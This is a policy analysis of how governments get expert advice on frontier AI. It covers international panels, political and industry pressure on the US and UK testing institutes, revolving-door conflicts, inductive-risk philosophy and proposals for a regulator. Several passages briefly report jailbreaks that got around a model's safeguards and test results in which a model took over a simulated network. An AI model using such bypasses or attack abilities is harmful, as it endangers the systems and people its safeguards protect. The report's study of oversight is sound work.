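Expert panels could be especially useful to legislators without a science office. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. Bengio chairs it, and AISI provides the secretariat. More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, published in February 2026. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to comment on drafts. The chair and writers decided the final text.

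Because nobody has to agree on every sentence, the report can describe a disagreement without resolving it. On loss of control, for example, it records that some experts think a catastrophe implausible and others think it likely, and it explains what evidence is missing. A legislator learns from this that the question is open, but not which group has the better argument. Governments also have less reason to feel bound by a text they did not approve. The United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second.

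In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a newer panel with wider membership, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any one country. The Secretary-General recommended the members, and the Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel must produce a yearly summary that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and the first was due at a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026. The panel covers AI's benefits, dangers and effects on development, so frontier models are only part of its subject.

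People often propose an "IPCC for AI", after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has assessed climate science for governments since 1988. The comparison helps to show what the AI panels gave up and why:

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the experts | Governments and observer organisations nominate; an elected bureau selects | The chair picks the writers; governments nominate advisers | Secretary-General, then the General Assembly | The Commission, within national quotas |
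| Who approves the text | Governments, line by line for the summary | The chair and writers | The panel | The panel |
| How often | Five to seven years for a full cycle, plus special reports | About once a year, plus short updates | Once a year | When needed |
| Unpublished company data | No right to it | No right to it | No right to it | Can request it through the AI Office |

Speed is the clearest difference. The IPCC finished its last two main syntheses in 2014 and 2023. A leading frontier AI model keeps its lead for a median of about seven weeks, and at that rate more than 60 models would take the lead in nine years. Even the yearly safety report goes out of date quickly, so two short updates were published in the autumn of 2025, between its first and second editions.

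Line-by-line approval is slow, and it lets a single government hold up a sentence it dislikes. But once governments have approved the summary, a minister can't easily dismiss the findings in Parliament as someone else's opinion. An AI panel could copy this only by giving up much of its speed, or perhaps by asking governments to approve a few conclusions that change slowly and leaving the figures to the scientists.

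The difference in data is harder to fix. Climate scientists can use satellite records and weather observations that public bodies collect, and other scientists can check their work. A yearly panel on AI, even with excellent scientists and full political support, would have to rely on what developers and testing institutes publish. Of the four panels, only the EU's has a legal way to obtain more data, and so far it has used the Commission's powers to help draft questions.

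A panel also needs someone to call its meetings. Congress created the US National AI Advisory Committee through an act that took effect in January 2021. The committee, whose members are appointed by the Commerce Secretary, is supposed to advise the president and report regularly to Congress on subjects such as American competitiveness and the state of AI science. By February 2026 it had reportedly held no public meeting since Trump took office 13 months earlier, although the law had not been repealed. OTA is also still authorized by law, but Congress itself stopped OTA's funding, while the advisory committee became inactive under an administration it was meant to advise.

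## What keeps advisers independent of ministers and companies

Advisers on frontier AI depend on ministers and companies, who may not welcome their advice and can influence it without making any of it false. Ministers appoint the head of a testing institute, set its budget and can decide what it publishes. Companies supply the models it tests. They also used to employ some of its staff and may employ them again.

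In AISI's April tests, Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated network in three of ten attempts. A report could truthfully open with the three successes or the seven failures. An official whose minister wants a case for new laws might lead with the successes, and one who hopes to join the developer next year might lead with the failures. Either could do so without realizing it. Decisions about whom to appoint, which models to test and which reports to release probably matter more than wording, because a careful reader can catch slanted wording by checking the figures, which is impossible if the report is never released.

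### Political control of CAISI

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to direct CAISI, then dropped him within days. Burns had moved across the country and given up shares in Anthropic to take the job, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Tom's Hardware and Transformer say he had been in the post for four days. According to the department's account, reported by Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Burns was still completing the formalities of joining when it selected Chris Fall instead. An official said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

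MeriTalk relays a more specific reason from the Washington Post, that Burns was asked to resign after the White House realised he used to work for Anthropic. Other outlets repeat this explanation, but they mostly cite the Post, so they add little confirmation. It is plausible because the administration was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk, and two lawsuits were under way.

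The White House's decision looks more like a reaction to one company than a general effort to protect CAISI from industry. A government might reasonably not want a recent Anthropic employee in charge of testing Anthropic's models, especially during a lawsuit. But Burns had already given up his shares, and the department could have kept him away from Anthropic's models for a year or two. The administration had also employed David Sacks, a venture capitalist, as its AI czar. Many of the people qualified to run CAISI have worked for a handful of developers, and they now know they could lose the job because of a quarrel between the president and a former employer.

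Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment was always meant to be temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks (*Scoop*, 2026). It had not named one by early November.

The administration also withdrew information about CAISI's work. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let CAISI test their models before release. According to the announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. By 11 May the department's page had disappeared. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reports that the link first produced an error message and later led to CAISI's own website. Neither the department nor the White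 House explained this to Reuters, and Transformer had still seen no explanation in July. Copies survive elsewhere, so the deletion hid very little. It could have been a mistake, though the department could easily have said so.

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's report, the pause was to last while the administration carried out an executive order that Trump had signed on 2 June. Officials were also increasingly worried that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, saying only that many agencies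 were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

The order created a second, classified testing process. It put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency in charge and lets the NSA's director decide when to share results with developers and researchers, according to the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026). Some officials complained to the Journal that a new group was getting work CAISI already did.

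Security concerns can justify removing details from a report. AISI, for example, leaves out instructions for simulated attacks but still publishes how often a model completes them.

#### Has CAISI started publishing again?

On 17 July, more than five weeks after the reported instruction, NIST released a summary of CAISI's findings on a Chinese model, *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) was therefore slightly too broad in November when it still described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research. CAISI has also kept publishing guidance. It helped write the October practices for handling AI incidents, and on 24 November it asked for comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). (Uplift is the amount a model adds to what a person could do without it.) In late November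 the GLM-5.2 assessment was still the latest news on CAISI's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

So CAISI can apparently publish its methods and at least some findings on Chinese models, but it does not seem to have published an assessment of an American model since June. The GLM-5.2 summary itself looks fair. CAISI judged that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, and that it may resist hijacking better than other Chinese models. It also found that the model's safeguards allow it to help develop cyberattacks. But even if everything CAISI published recently is accurate, a member of Congress who relied on it could get a distorted picture, because it covers the weaknesses of a Chinese model and not those of the newest American ones.

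There is an innocent explanation for some of this. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, so CAISI had no confidential agreement with its developer to protect.

#### What Congress could do about it

Members of both parties objected to the secrecy. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios in a letter to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", because open findings help American researchers and companies. On 3 August five Democratic senators asked how the administration decides to restrict access to advanced models. They wanted an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary, and a framework set out in law, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

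An administration can ignore letters like these. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, complained in October that the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. She told it to respond by 6 November, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). The press release does not mention CAISI, so her requests may have been about other parts of the department, but a department that doesn't answer those is unlikely to be more forthcoming about CAISI. From January a Democrat will chair the committee and can try to compel answers with a subpoena, which Lofgren could not do in the minority.

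Going to court has also been slow. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents about the administration's voluntary testing framework, and the two sides reached an agreement in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the National Cyber Director's office later declined to hand over key documents. The New Republic's *Trump Team Axes Cybersecurity Official at the Worst Time* reports that Cairncross is now leaving that office. His successor could lift the pause on CAISI's reports, but there is no sign yet that the administration plans to.

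### Influence and independence in Britain

British ministers have similar control over AISI and have used it more gently. Peter Kyle renamed and redirected the institute in 2025, but no minister is known to have stopped it from publishing a model assessment. This may be partly luck, because AISI's warnings about the pace of AI have suited Burnham. A harder test would be a finding that embarrassed the government, such as that an AI system it had just bought for the health service was easy to manipulate.

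Advisers can gain influence by being close to ministers. Jade Leung, for example, is both a leader of AISI and an adviser at the centre of government. She understands how AISI produces its test results and can take them to the prime minister without several layers of officials simplifying them on the way. She can also tell AISI which decisions are coming, so that it tests what ministers need to know. CAISI had nobody in a comparable position when the White House decided what to do about Mythos.

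The risk is that the same person helps produce the evidence and make the policy. An adviser who has recommended a policy has a reason to hope the next test supports it. Junior staff may guess which results Downing Street would welcome and put more work into those. There is no evidence that any of this has happened at AISI, and two other directors signed the November letter to Burnham. But an MP who doubts the government's policy could reasonably ask whether AISI's warning was separate from the policy announced with it, and neither Leung nor AISI could easily prove that it was.

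### How companies can influence an institute

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. AISI is not a regulator, but the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee thought in 2024 that it faced the same danger. According to Whittaker's summary in *Large language models and generative AI*, the committee called for stronger governance and transparency at the institute and its parent department. It also asked the government to say publicly what safeguards it had arranged for people in senior AI roles, and to confirm within six months of an appointment that they were in place.

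Besides the usual concern that companies will persuade a government to be lenient, the committee worried about developers of open and closed models each seeking rules that would suit them. It also thought the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. A company with a closed model can gain from strict rules if they burden its open competitors more, so companies may encourage an institute to exaggerate some dangers as well as play down others.

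Companies may also want a stronger testing institute. OpenAI called for more support for CAISI shortly before the administration paused its reports. OpenAI may want better tests, but developers also benefit from a good result from a government tester, and voluntary testing constrains them less than a regulator would.

CAISI's official role makes this harder to manage, because it tests the industry's products and is also the industry's main point of contact in the US government. The same official could help a company and then have to decide how bluntly to describe the flaws in its model.

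Companies can also influence the tests. Scale AI developed the DualChem chemistry test with CAISI and then used it to test about 30 frontier models, according to FedScoop. Meta, which develops frontier models, had bought 49% of Scale in 2025. Experts chose and reviewed the questions, and nothing suggests that they favoured Meta. But deciding which chemistry questions count as dangerous affects which models look safe, and outsiders cannot see most of the questions.

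#### Moving between government and the laboratories

The institutes need people who have built frontier models, so they hire from the companies they test. Paul Christiano, who leads AI safety work at CAISI, used to lead an OpenAI team that worked on making models behave as intended. Leung also worked at OpenAI. People move in the other direction as well. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. In October that year Rishi Sunak, who had founded the UK institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft, and said he would give the pay to charity.

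None of these moves is improper in itself, and someone who has worked at a laboratory may know where its tests are weak. The more likely problem is that former colleagues share assumptions, so they may agree too easily about which risks are serious or which evidence is good enough. An official who expects to apply for a job at a developer also has a reason to avoid making enemies there.

The clearest recent dispute in Britain over advisers' independence concerns Matt Clifford. He had been the prime minister's AI adviser and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on ambitious research. In early September 2026, news broke that he was joining Anthropic. He planned to remain chair of ARIA, and Anthropic told the media that, under an arrangement with the business department, he would take no part in ARIA business related to the company.

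Chi Onwurah called this a "clear conflict of interest" in her House of Commons letter to Kanishka Narayan on 4 September, and described the new job as global lobbying. She asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to it, and what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, even by accident. By 7 September Clifford had resigned from ARIA. Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, wrote to the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, that day. In *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), he asked when Clifford had told Reynolds about the job, what the arrangement contained and whether the government would publish it. He also complained that the department had not told his committee about the resignation directly.

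Recusal, or stepping aside from particular decisions, would have stopped Clifford from voting on a grant to Anthropic. It would have done much less to keep what he learned as chair of ARIA from influencing his other job. The chair can see plans and early results from many AI researchers, including some whose work could be valuable to Anthropic or its competitors. Onwurah's last question was whether the government thought any conflict was too serious for recusal, and this case suggests that it should.

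There is no evidence that Clifford passed anything on. ARIA does not test frontier models for the government, so the case shows more about how ministers handle senior appointments than about AISI. But the same reasoning applies more strongly to a testing institute, whose staff may know about weaknesses in several competitors' unreleased models.

The UK government can make departing officials wait before they start a new job, for up to two years in the most serious cases, or ban them from lobbying. A long wait for everyone at AISI would discourage the people it most wants, who come for a short time and expect to return to industry. AISI could instead publish senior staff's financial interests and keep recruits from working on their former employers' models for a year. That restriction would still be awkward for a small team if its best cyber tester came from OpenAI and OpenAI had the most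 important new model.

### What protects other advisers

In October 2009 Alan Johnson, then Home Secretary, dismissed David Nutt as chair of the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs. Nutt, a psychopharmacologist, had criticised the government in a published lecture for moving cannabis into a stricter legal class against the council's advice. He had also argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than several illegal drugs. Johnson objected that nobody could both advise the government and campaign against its policy. Several members of the council resigned in protest.

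An act of 1971 had created the drugs council and required ministers to consult it before changing a drug's legal class, but this did not protect its chair from dismissal. In 2010 the government adopted principles for scientific advice that allow advisers to publish and discuss their advice even when it contradicts government policy, subject to normal confidentiality. Under the principles, ministers should not reject advice before it is published, and should normally meet a committee's chair before deciding to overrule its advice. Advisers should make clear in what capacity they are speaking.

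These principles are not law, and they don't cover AISI's scientists because they exclude civil servants. Even if they did cover them, they would do less for them than for Nutt. Most of the evidence on drugs was public, so he could keep making his argument, and he soon set up an independent committee of scientists to do so. A dismissed AISI scientist would lose access to unreleased models and would still have to keep the companies' secrets.

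The Climate Change Committee has stronger protection. Under the Climate Change Act 2008, it advises the government on legal limits for the country's emissions and must publish that advice. Ministers can choose a different limit but must publish their reasons. The committee also reports to Parliament on progress every year by the end of June, and the government must reply by mid-October. Ministers can give the committee some directions, but not about the content of its advice. They still control its appointments and funding, and it had no permanent chair for about two years between 2023 and 2025.

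The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the official forecasts for the economy and public finances, is better protected against a hostile minister. A 2011 act gave it complete discretion over how it does its work and a right to the government information it needs. The Chancellor of the Exchequer needs the agreement of the House of Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss the OBR's chair.

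Even this law let the Chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announce large tax cuts in September 2022 without asking the OBR for a forecast. Investors sold British government bonds, and Kwarteng lost his job three weeks later. Parliament changed the law in 2024, so the OBR now assesses major measures even if the chancellor doesn't ask.

An American case suggests that a legal duty to publish depends heavily on officials obeying it. The Pentagon has an independent office that checks whether new weapons work, and the law requires the office to put its annual reports online. In 2026 the Pentagon moved them behind a login that requires a Defense Department card, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to find American weaknesses in the reports. The Defense Secretary had already ordered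 cuts of about 74% to the office's staff and nearly 80% to its budget. The weapons office resembles CAISI more than a climate committee does, because it tests dangerous technology and handles secrets. The case suggests that a law should protect an adviser's budget as well as its duty to publish, and give someone outside the executive a way to enforce both.

### What a testing institute could have

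Most of these protections do not involve secret information at all, so a testing institute could have them without much difficulty:

| Protection | Who has it now | Could a testing institute have it? |
|---|---|---|
| A committee of the legislature must agree to the appointment or dismissal of the head | OBR | Yes |
| Ministers cannot direct the content of advice | Climate Change Committee | Yes, though ministers could still suggest what to test |
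| The government must respond by a deadline | Climate Change Committee | Yes, but within weeks, since new models appear so often |
| A duty to publish | Climate Change Committee, OBR | Partly, with security and commercial details removed |
| A legal right to information | OBR, from the government | Only if the law also covered developers |
| Freedom to speak in public | Independent advisers, under the 2010 principles | For published findings, but not for confidential ones |

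Publication is the hardest to arrange. One model is the UK's Intelligence and Security Committee, made up of MPs and peers who can see classified material. It sends its reports to the prime minister, who can have damaging passages removed, and asterisks mark the gaps so that readers know something is missing. But the process gives the prime minister control over timing. The committee sent its report on Russian interference to Boris Johnson in October 2019, and the public did not see it until July 2020, after a general election. A law for AISI would need a publication deadline, perhaps with the full version going to a few security-cleared members of Parliament on the same day.

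The institute could handle commercial secrets similarly. It might give a developer two weeks to correct errors and ask for trade secrets to be removed, but the institute would make the final decision.

A law like this would protect AISI from ministers but not from companies. A developer that disliked a report could stop supplying models, just as companies can limit the access of the private evaluators they invite. Only a legal right of access would remove that threat. A more modest measure would require the institute to tell the legislature promptly which models it had asked for and not received. MPs would then have learned about Mythos 5.1 as a matter of routine, and a developer would know that refusing would damage its public reputation.

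The bills in Congress would do little to protect CAISI's independence. H.R. 9363 would leave its director as easy to dismiss as now, though it calls for a study of moving CAISI out of NIST. Transformer reports that some members have discussed moving it to the Energy, State or War departments, because Commerce, NIST's parent department, has a mission to promote growth that can conflict with looking for dangers. A move might reduce companies' influence, but another cabinet secretary would then have the same control over CAISI.

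### Would anyone listen?

Ministers may stop sharing their plans with an institute they cannot control. They might hire a more agreeable adviser and treat the institute's reports as one more outside opinion. Leung's access to the prime minister would be hard to preserve if AISI were as separate from the government as the OBR is.

But CAISI's experience with Mythos is a reason to doubt that dependence gives advisers influence. AISI's influence may come more from its size, its results and two prime ministers' interest in AI than from its lack of legal protection.

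Governments have also listened to the independent bodies, at least when the law or the markets make ministers pay attention. They set the first six carbon budgets at the levels the Climate Change Committee recommended, though the committee has often found that their policies fall short of what the budgets require. Chancellors take the OBR seriously partly because investors do. An AI testing institute has no equivalent of the bond market to make ministers listen, and governments make few regular decisions about frontier AI for which a law could require its advice. They decided what to do about Mythos within days, and an adviser with direct access to the decision-makers would have been more useful then than one with a right to a written reply.

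Britain could try to keep both advantages by giving the two jobs to different people. The prime minister would have a private technical adviser, and AISI would publish its findings under a director whom ministers could not easily dismiss. The adviser could then argue for a policy without casting doubt on AISI's tests. But the government would have to find two people with Leung's combination of technical knowledge and political trust, and the adviser might have less influence without an institute to run.

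## Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

Even an adviser free from pressure by ministers and companies can't determine which risks a government should accept. Testing can help estimate how likely a model is to cause a particular harm, but how bad that harm would be, and how much is worth giving up to avoid it, depend partly on what people value.

### A simple decision rule

Risk analysts often start by comparing the expected loss with the cost of preventing it. On this rule, a government should act if

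p × L > C

where p is the probability of the loss if the government does nothing, L is the size of the loss, and C is the cost of acting. The simplest version assumes that acting removes the risk completely.

In a made-up example, a new model might help criminals shut down hospital computers across a region, and the government could delay its release at a cost of £200 million, mostly in lost business. One minister values the loss from a shutdown at £10 billion, because she gives great weight to patients' lives and to public trust in the health service. Another, thinking mainly of repair bills and cancelled operations, values it at £2 billion. Their experts put the probability of a shutdown at 5%.

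| | Loss valued at £10 billion | Loss valued at £2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Probability above which delay is worthwhile (C ÷ L) | 2% | 10% |
| Expected loss at 5% (p × L) | £500 million | £100 million |
| Decision at 5% | Delay the release | Allow the release |

Both ministers can fully accept the 5% estimate and still make opposite decisions. More testing might narrow it to between 4% and 6%, but they would still disagree.

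The rule can help even when nobody has a good estimate of p, as is usual with frontier AI. The first minister only needs to judge whether the probability is above 2%, without knowing that it is 5%. An expert who would refuse to give a precise figure may be willing to say whether it is above 2%.

A delay seldom removes the whole risk, though. If criminals could do half as much damage with another model, a delay would prevent only half the expected loss, and the two break-even probabilities would double to 4% and 20%. If a delay prevented only a quarter of the loss, the break-even probabilities would be 8% and 40%, and neither minister should delay if the probability of the loss were 5%. A government therefore needs to know how much a new model adds to the danger from models people can already use.

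The rule also leaves out some things people care about. It treats a 1% chance of losing £100 billion as equal to a certain loss of £1 billion, but many people would pay more to avoid the first, especially if a country could not recover from it. In the hospital example, companies pay for the delay while patients bear the risk, and a minister can't tell from the calculation whether that is fair.

### Experts make value judgments too

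Philosophers of science have argued for decades that it is hard to divide the work so that experts supply p and politicians supply L and C.

In his classic paper *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner wanted much better evidence that a drug contained no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles had no defects. An adviser who tells a minister only that a model is "safe" or "dangerous" has already picked a value for C ÷ L in the rule above, perhaps without noticing.

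Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists can report the probability of a hypothesis without accepting or rejecting it, and let someone else decide what to do. This is good advice for a testing institute, because it is better to tell a minister "about 5%" than "safe". But Rudner had anticipated the reply, arguing that somebody still has to decide that the evidence for "about 5%" is good enough to report.

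Heather Douglas added in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that such choices come up long before the final report. Her main example was research on dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which ones showed cancer. The more doubtful slides a pathologist counts as cancer, the more dangerous dioxin will look. AISI's testers also have to classify doubtful results. After the configuration error in Zero Energy, for example, AISI had to decide whether GPT-6.2 Astra's runs still counted as successes.

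Even the number of tests an institute runs depends on values. Suppose a model fails every time it attempts an attack, and the institute wants to be 95% confident that the model's true success rate is below some limit. If the attempts are independent, the institute needs 29 failures in a row to rule out a rate above 10%, and 149 to rule out a rate above 2%. Someone who thinks a successful attack would be a catastrophe will want 149 tests. Nobody can choose between these limits on technical grounds alone, and the 95% is itself a convention about how often it is acceptable to be wrong.

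Gregor Betz defended the older view in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013). He argued that scientists can avoid these judgments by hedging until their claims are beyond reasonable doubt, for instance by giving a wide range instead of one figure. That works up to a point. AISI could report that a model succeeded in three of ten attempts, which nobody would dispute, but a minister with an hour to decide would still need to know what that result meant, and an official would probably interpret it for her.

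This does not mean that experts should decide which risks are acceptable. Douglas thinks values can legitimately affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but should never be a reason to believe something. A testing institute should therefore publish the choices that could have changed its result, such as how many attempts it made and which doubtful runs it counted, so that a legislator who worries about a different kind of mistake can adjust for them.

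### Recommending or setting out options

Roger Pielke, a political scientist, asked in *The Honest Broker* (2007) how far an adviser should go beyond the facts. An issue advocate argues for one course of action, while an honest broker sets out the available options and lets the decision-maker choose. Pielke objected to advocates who present their preferred policy as if the science required it, not to open advocacy. Reports by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which listed Congress's options and recommended none, came close to honest brokering.

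A critic can reply that the broker also influences the choice. If a paper on frontier AI lists voluntary testing, licensing and a complete ban, licensing looks moderate, but it becomes the extreme option if the ban is left out. Sheila Jasanoff found something similar in *The Fifth Branch* (1990), her study of scientific committees that advised US regulators, where advisers and officials negotiated over where the science ended and the policy began.

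Pielke's distinction still holds despite this criticism if it is about openness. Nobody can write a perfectly neutral list of options, but readers can see what is on it and ask for additions. He also thought that a group with varied opinions would make a better broker than one person, which is a reason to prefer bodies whose board members come from several political parties.

### The main proposals

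The proposals in Britain and the United States mostly accept that AI policy needs expert evidence. They disagree about who should set the limits and who, if anyone, should be able to stop a model:

| Proposal | Who would set the limits | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers decide, with a new UK regulator | Ministers, answering to Parliament | The new regulator |
| One UK regulator for all AI | The regulator, within an AI act | The regulator |
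| AISI becomes the regulator | Parliament or AISI, depending on the act | AISI |
| Voluntary testing and existing UK regulators | Ministers and regulators, each in their own field | Nobody in the UK, before release |
| CAISI concentrates on standards | Left open; standards would inform whoever decides | Nobody at CAISI |

#### Ministers decide and a new regulator enforces

In *Guardrails for growth*, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that decisions about acceptable risk "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". The committee, whose 11 members come from three parties, put the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds first among the ten gaps it listed. AISI would supply technical evidence to the ministers who set the limits.

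A separate regulator would enforce the limits. According to the Society for Computers & Law, it could require independent checks of safety claims, pause dangerous training or testing, delay or forbid a release, and suspend a service already running. A developer would need a new assessment whenever a model's abilities, safeguards or uses changed substantially. The committee also thinks that companies, the public and Parliament are entitled to know who sets the limits and on what evidence, how anyone can challenge the limits, and who acts when a developer breaks them.

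Ministers may not be good at deciding how much risk is acceptable. They have no special insight into which probability of disaster is tolerable, and they could easily set a lax limit when a developer promises investment and a harsh one after a frightening headline. But developers already make such decisions themselves. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that on 30 November Dario Amodei said Anthropic was delaying the next stage of work on its latest model by six weeks to make it safer. That may have been wise, but voters can't remove Amodei if he gets the next decision wrong.

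Most leading developers are American or Chinese, and the committee admits that they are beyond the UK's legal reach. A British regulator could keep a model off the British market but could not stop a company from training it in California, and some of the worst dangers might arise during training. The committee therefore wants an international convention, though it does not want the government to wait for one.

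#### One regulator that also makes policy

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had reached a different answer in September in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Its chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, wanted a single regulator to "set policy, monitor performance" and enforce the rules, according to LBC's *UK 'ill-equipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI*. The committee proposed a new AI act under which the regulator would write codes of practice and impose penalties, and Parliament would ban some uses, such as subliminal manipulation (ITPro, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*).

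Britain has let a regulator set limits on risk before. The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates safety at work, published its limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable for workers. For members of the public the limit is 1 in 10,000, because they have not chosen the risk and other people may get the benefit. That tenfold difference is a value judgment that no experiment could settle. An unelected body made it, but the figures are public, so ministers and MPs can object to them.

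Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, warn that one body could lack the specialist knowledge to regulate AI in fields as different as healthcare and legal services. This criticism is fair for a regulator of all AI but weaker for one that deals only with frontier models, because medical expertise would not help much in judging whether a model can break into company networks.

#### AISI as the regulator

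Supporters of this option want to use the experts Britain already has. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a LabourList article for Labour supporters, called AISI "well positioned to become the regulator of choice". It argued for a law, enforced by AISI, against trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than people.

In June 2026 a peer asked the government to give AISI the narrower power to delay or prevent the launch of dangerous models, in a House of Lords exchange reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The peer said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their launch, including some that might produce instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both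 models but did not say whether Anthropic had fixed the problems AISI found.

As with the EU AI Office, developers might tell AISI less if it could punish them. AISI's scientists would also decide which risks the public should bear, unless the law set the limits for them. A law could reduce both problems by letting AISI delay a launch for only a week or two, after which a minister would have to publish reasons for extending the delay. Developers would still have something to fear, but less than if AISI could fine them, and the minister, whom Parliament can question, would decide which risks are acceptable.

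#### Voluntary testing and existing regulators

Until the autumn, the government held that regulators should deal with nearly all AI at the point of use. In April 2026 an MP asked about compulsory independent assessments for AI with dangerous offensive abilities. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that AISI had tested more than 30 models and that its findings had led to changes before release, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He did not say whether compulsory assessments would be a good idea.

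Several regulators partly supported the government's position when they told the human rights committee that their biggest difficulty was a shortage of resources rather than a lack of legal powers (Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*). But they were talking about their own fields. A financial regulator can examine how a bank uses a model, and a medicines regulator can examine a diagnostic tool, but neither is responsible for finding out whether a general-purpose model could help someone attack a hospital.

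The government could reply that a law would not guarantee access either. If the White House asked a company to keep a model in the United States, a British law requiring access would force the company to choose between the two governments, and it would probably choose the American one. This is a good reason not to expect too much of a legal right of access, but it doesn't explain why Britain should have no power over a model that the company wants to sell there.

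Burnham has moved some way towards the select committee's view. On 30 November he said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public", according to 10 Downing Street. His proposed international agreement would have independent experts check that developers were managing the risks, and AISI would publish draft standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. But he asked companies only to be transparent, and did not say in any of his four principles how much risk is too much. Governments normally answer a select committee's report within two months, so a formal reply to *Guardrails for growth* should come around mid-January 2027.

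#### Standards before evaluations

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology official, told a House hearing early in 2026 that CAISI should "focus on what NIST is really good at", meaning standards. He supported putting CAISI into law. MeriTalk reports that he believed good standards would help many industries adopt AI. Under this approach, the government provides a reliable way to measure a model, and the model's customers or their regulators judge whether the result is good enough.

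Jay Obernolte argued at the same hearing that CAISI's evaluations were essential too, because they would give tools to the regulators of particular industries. He seems to be right, since it is hard to write a standard for measuring an ability that nobody has tried to measure. Standards also contain value judgments. Requiring testers to make 29 attempts instead of 149 would partly decide how much risk is acceptable, and would do so in a technical document that few legislators would read.

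Kratsios could answer that CAISI can test models to develop standards. By July he was telling Congress that CAISI needed more resources to recruit testing experts. His remaining disagreement with Obernolte may be mostly about emphasis. Neither has said who should decide when a test result is bad enough to keep a model off the market.

### The export restriction of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government had to decide at short notice how much risk was acceptable. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, traces the decision to a researcher at Amazon who found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in Anthropic's Fable 5. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the warning to officials, who feared the jailbreak could enable cyberattacks.

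On 12 June the Commerce Department put export controls on Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. One peer told the House of Lords that Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to cut off everyone who was not a US citizen. The company disabled both models for all users, perhaps because it had no quick way to check nationality.

Although the Commerce Department signed the order, at least seven senior officials had joined the discussions, according to a Politico report relayed by Transformer. They included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, but nobody from CAISI. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following Monday. CAISI's earlier tests of the model seem to have made little difference to the decision.

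Anthropic objected that the same jailbreak worked on models that had been on the market for months. In terms of the decision rule, it was arguing that the order would prevent little of the expected loss, because attackers could use those other models. CAISI would have been well placed to check this by trying the jailbreak on several models. The administration published no such comparison, so outsiders can't tell whether officials thought Anthropic was wrong or that even a small reduction in the danger justified the order.

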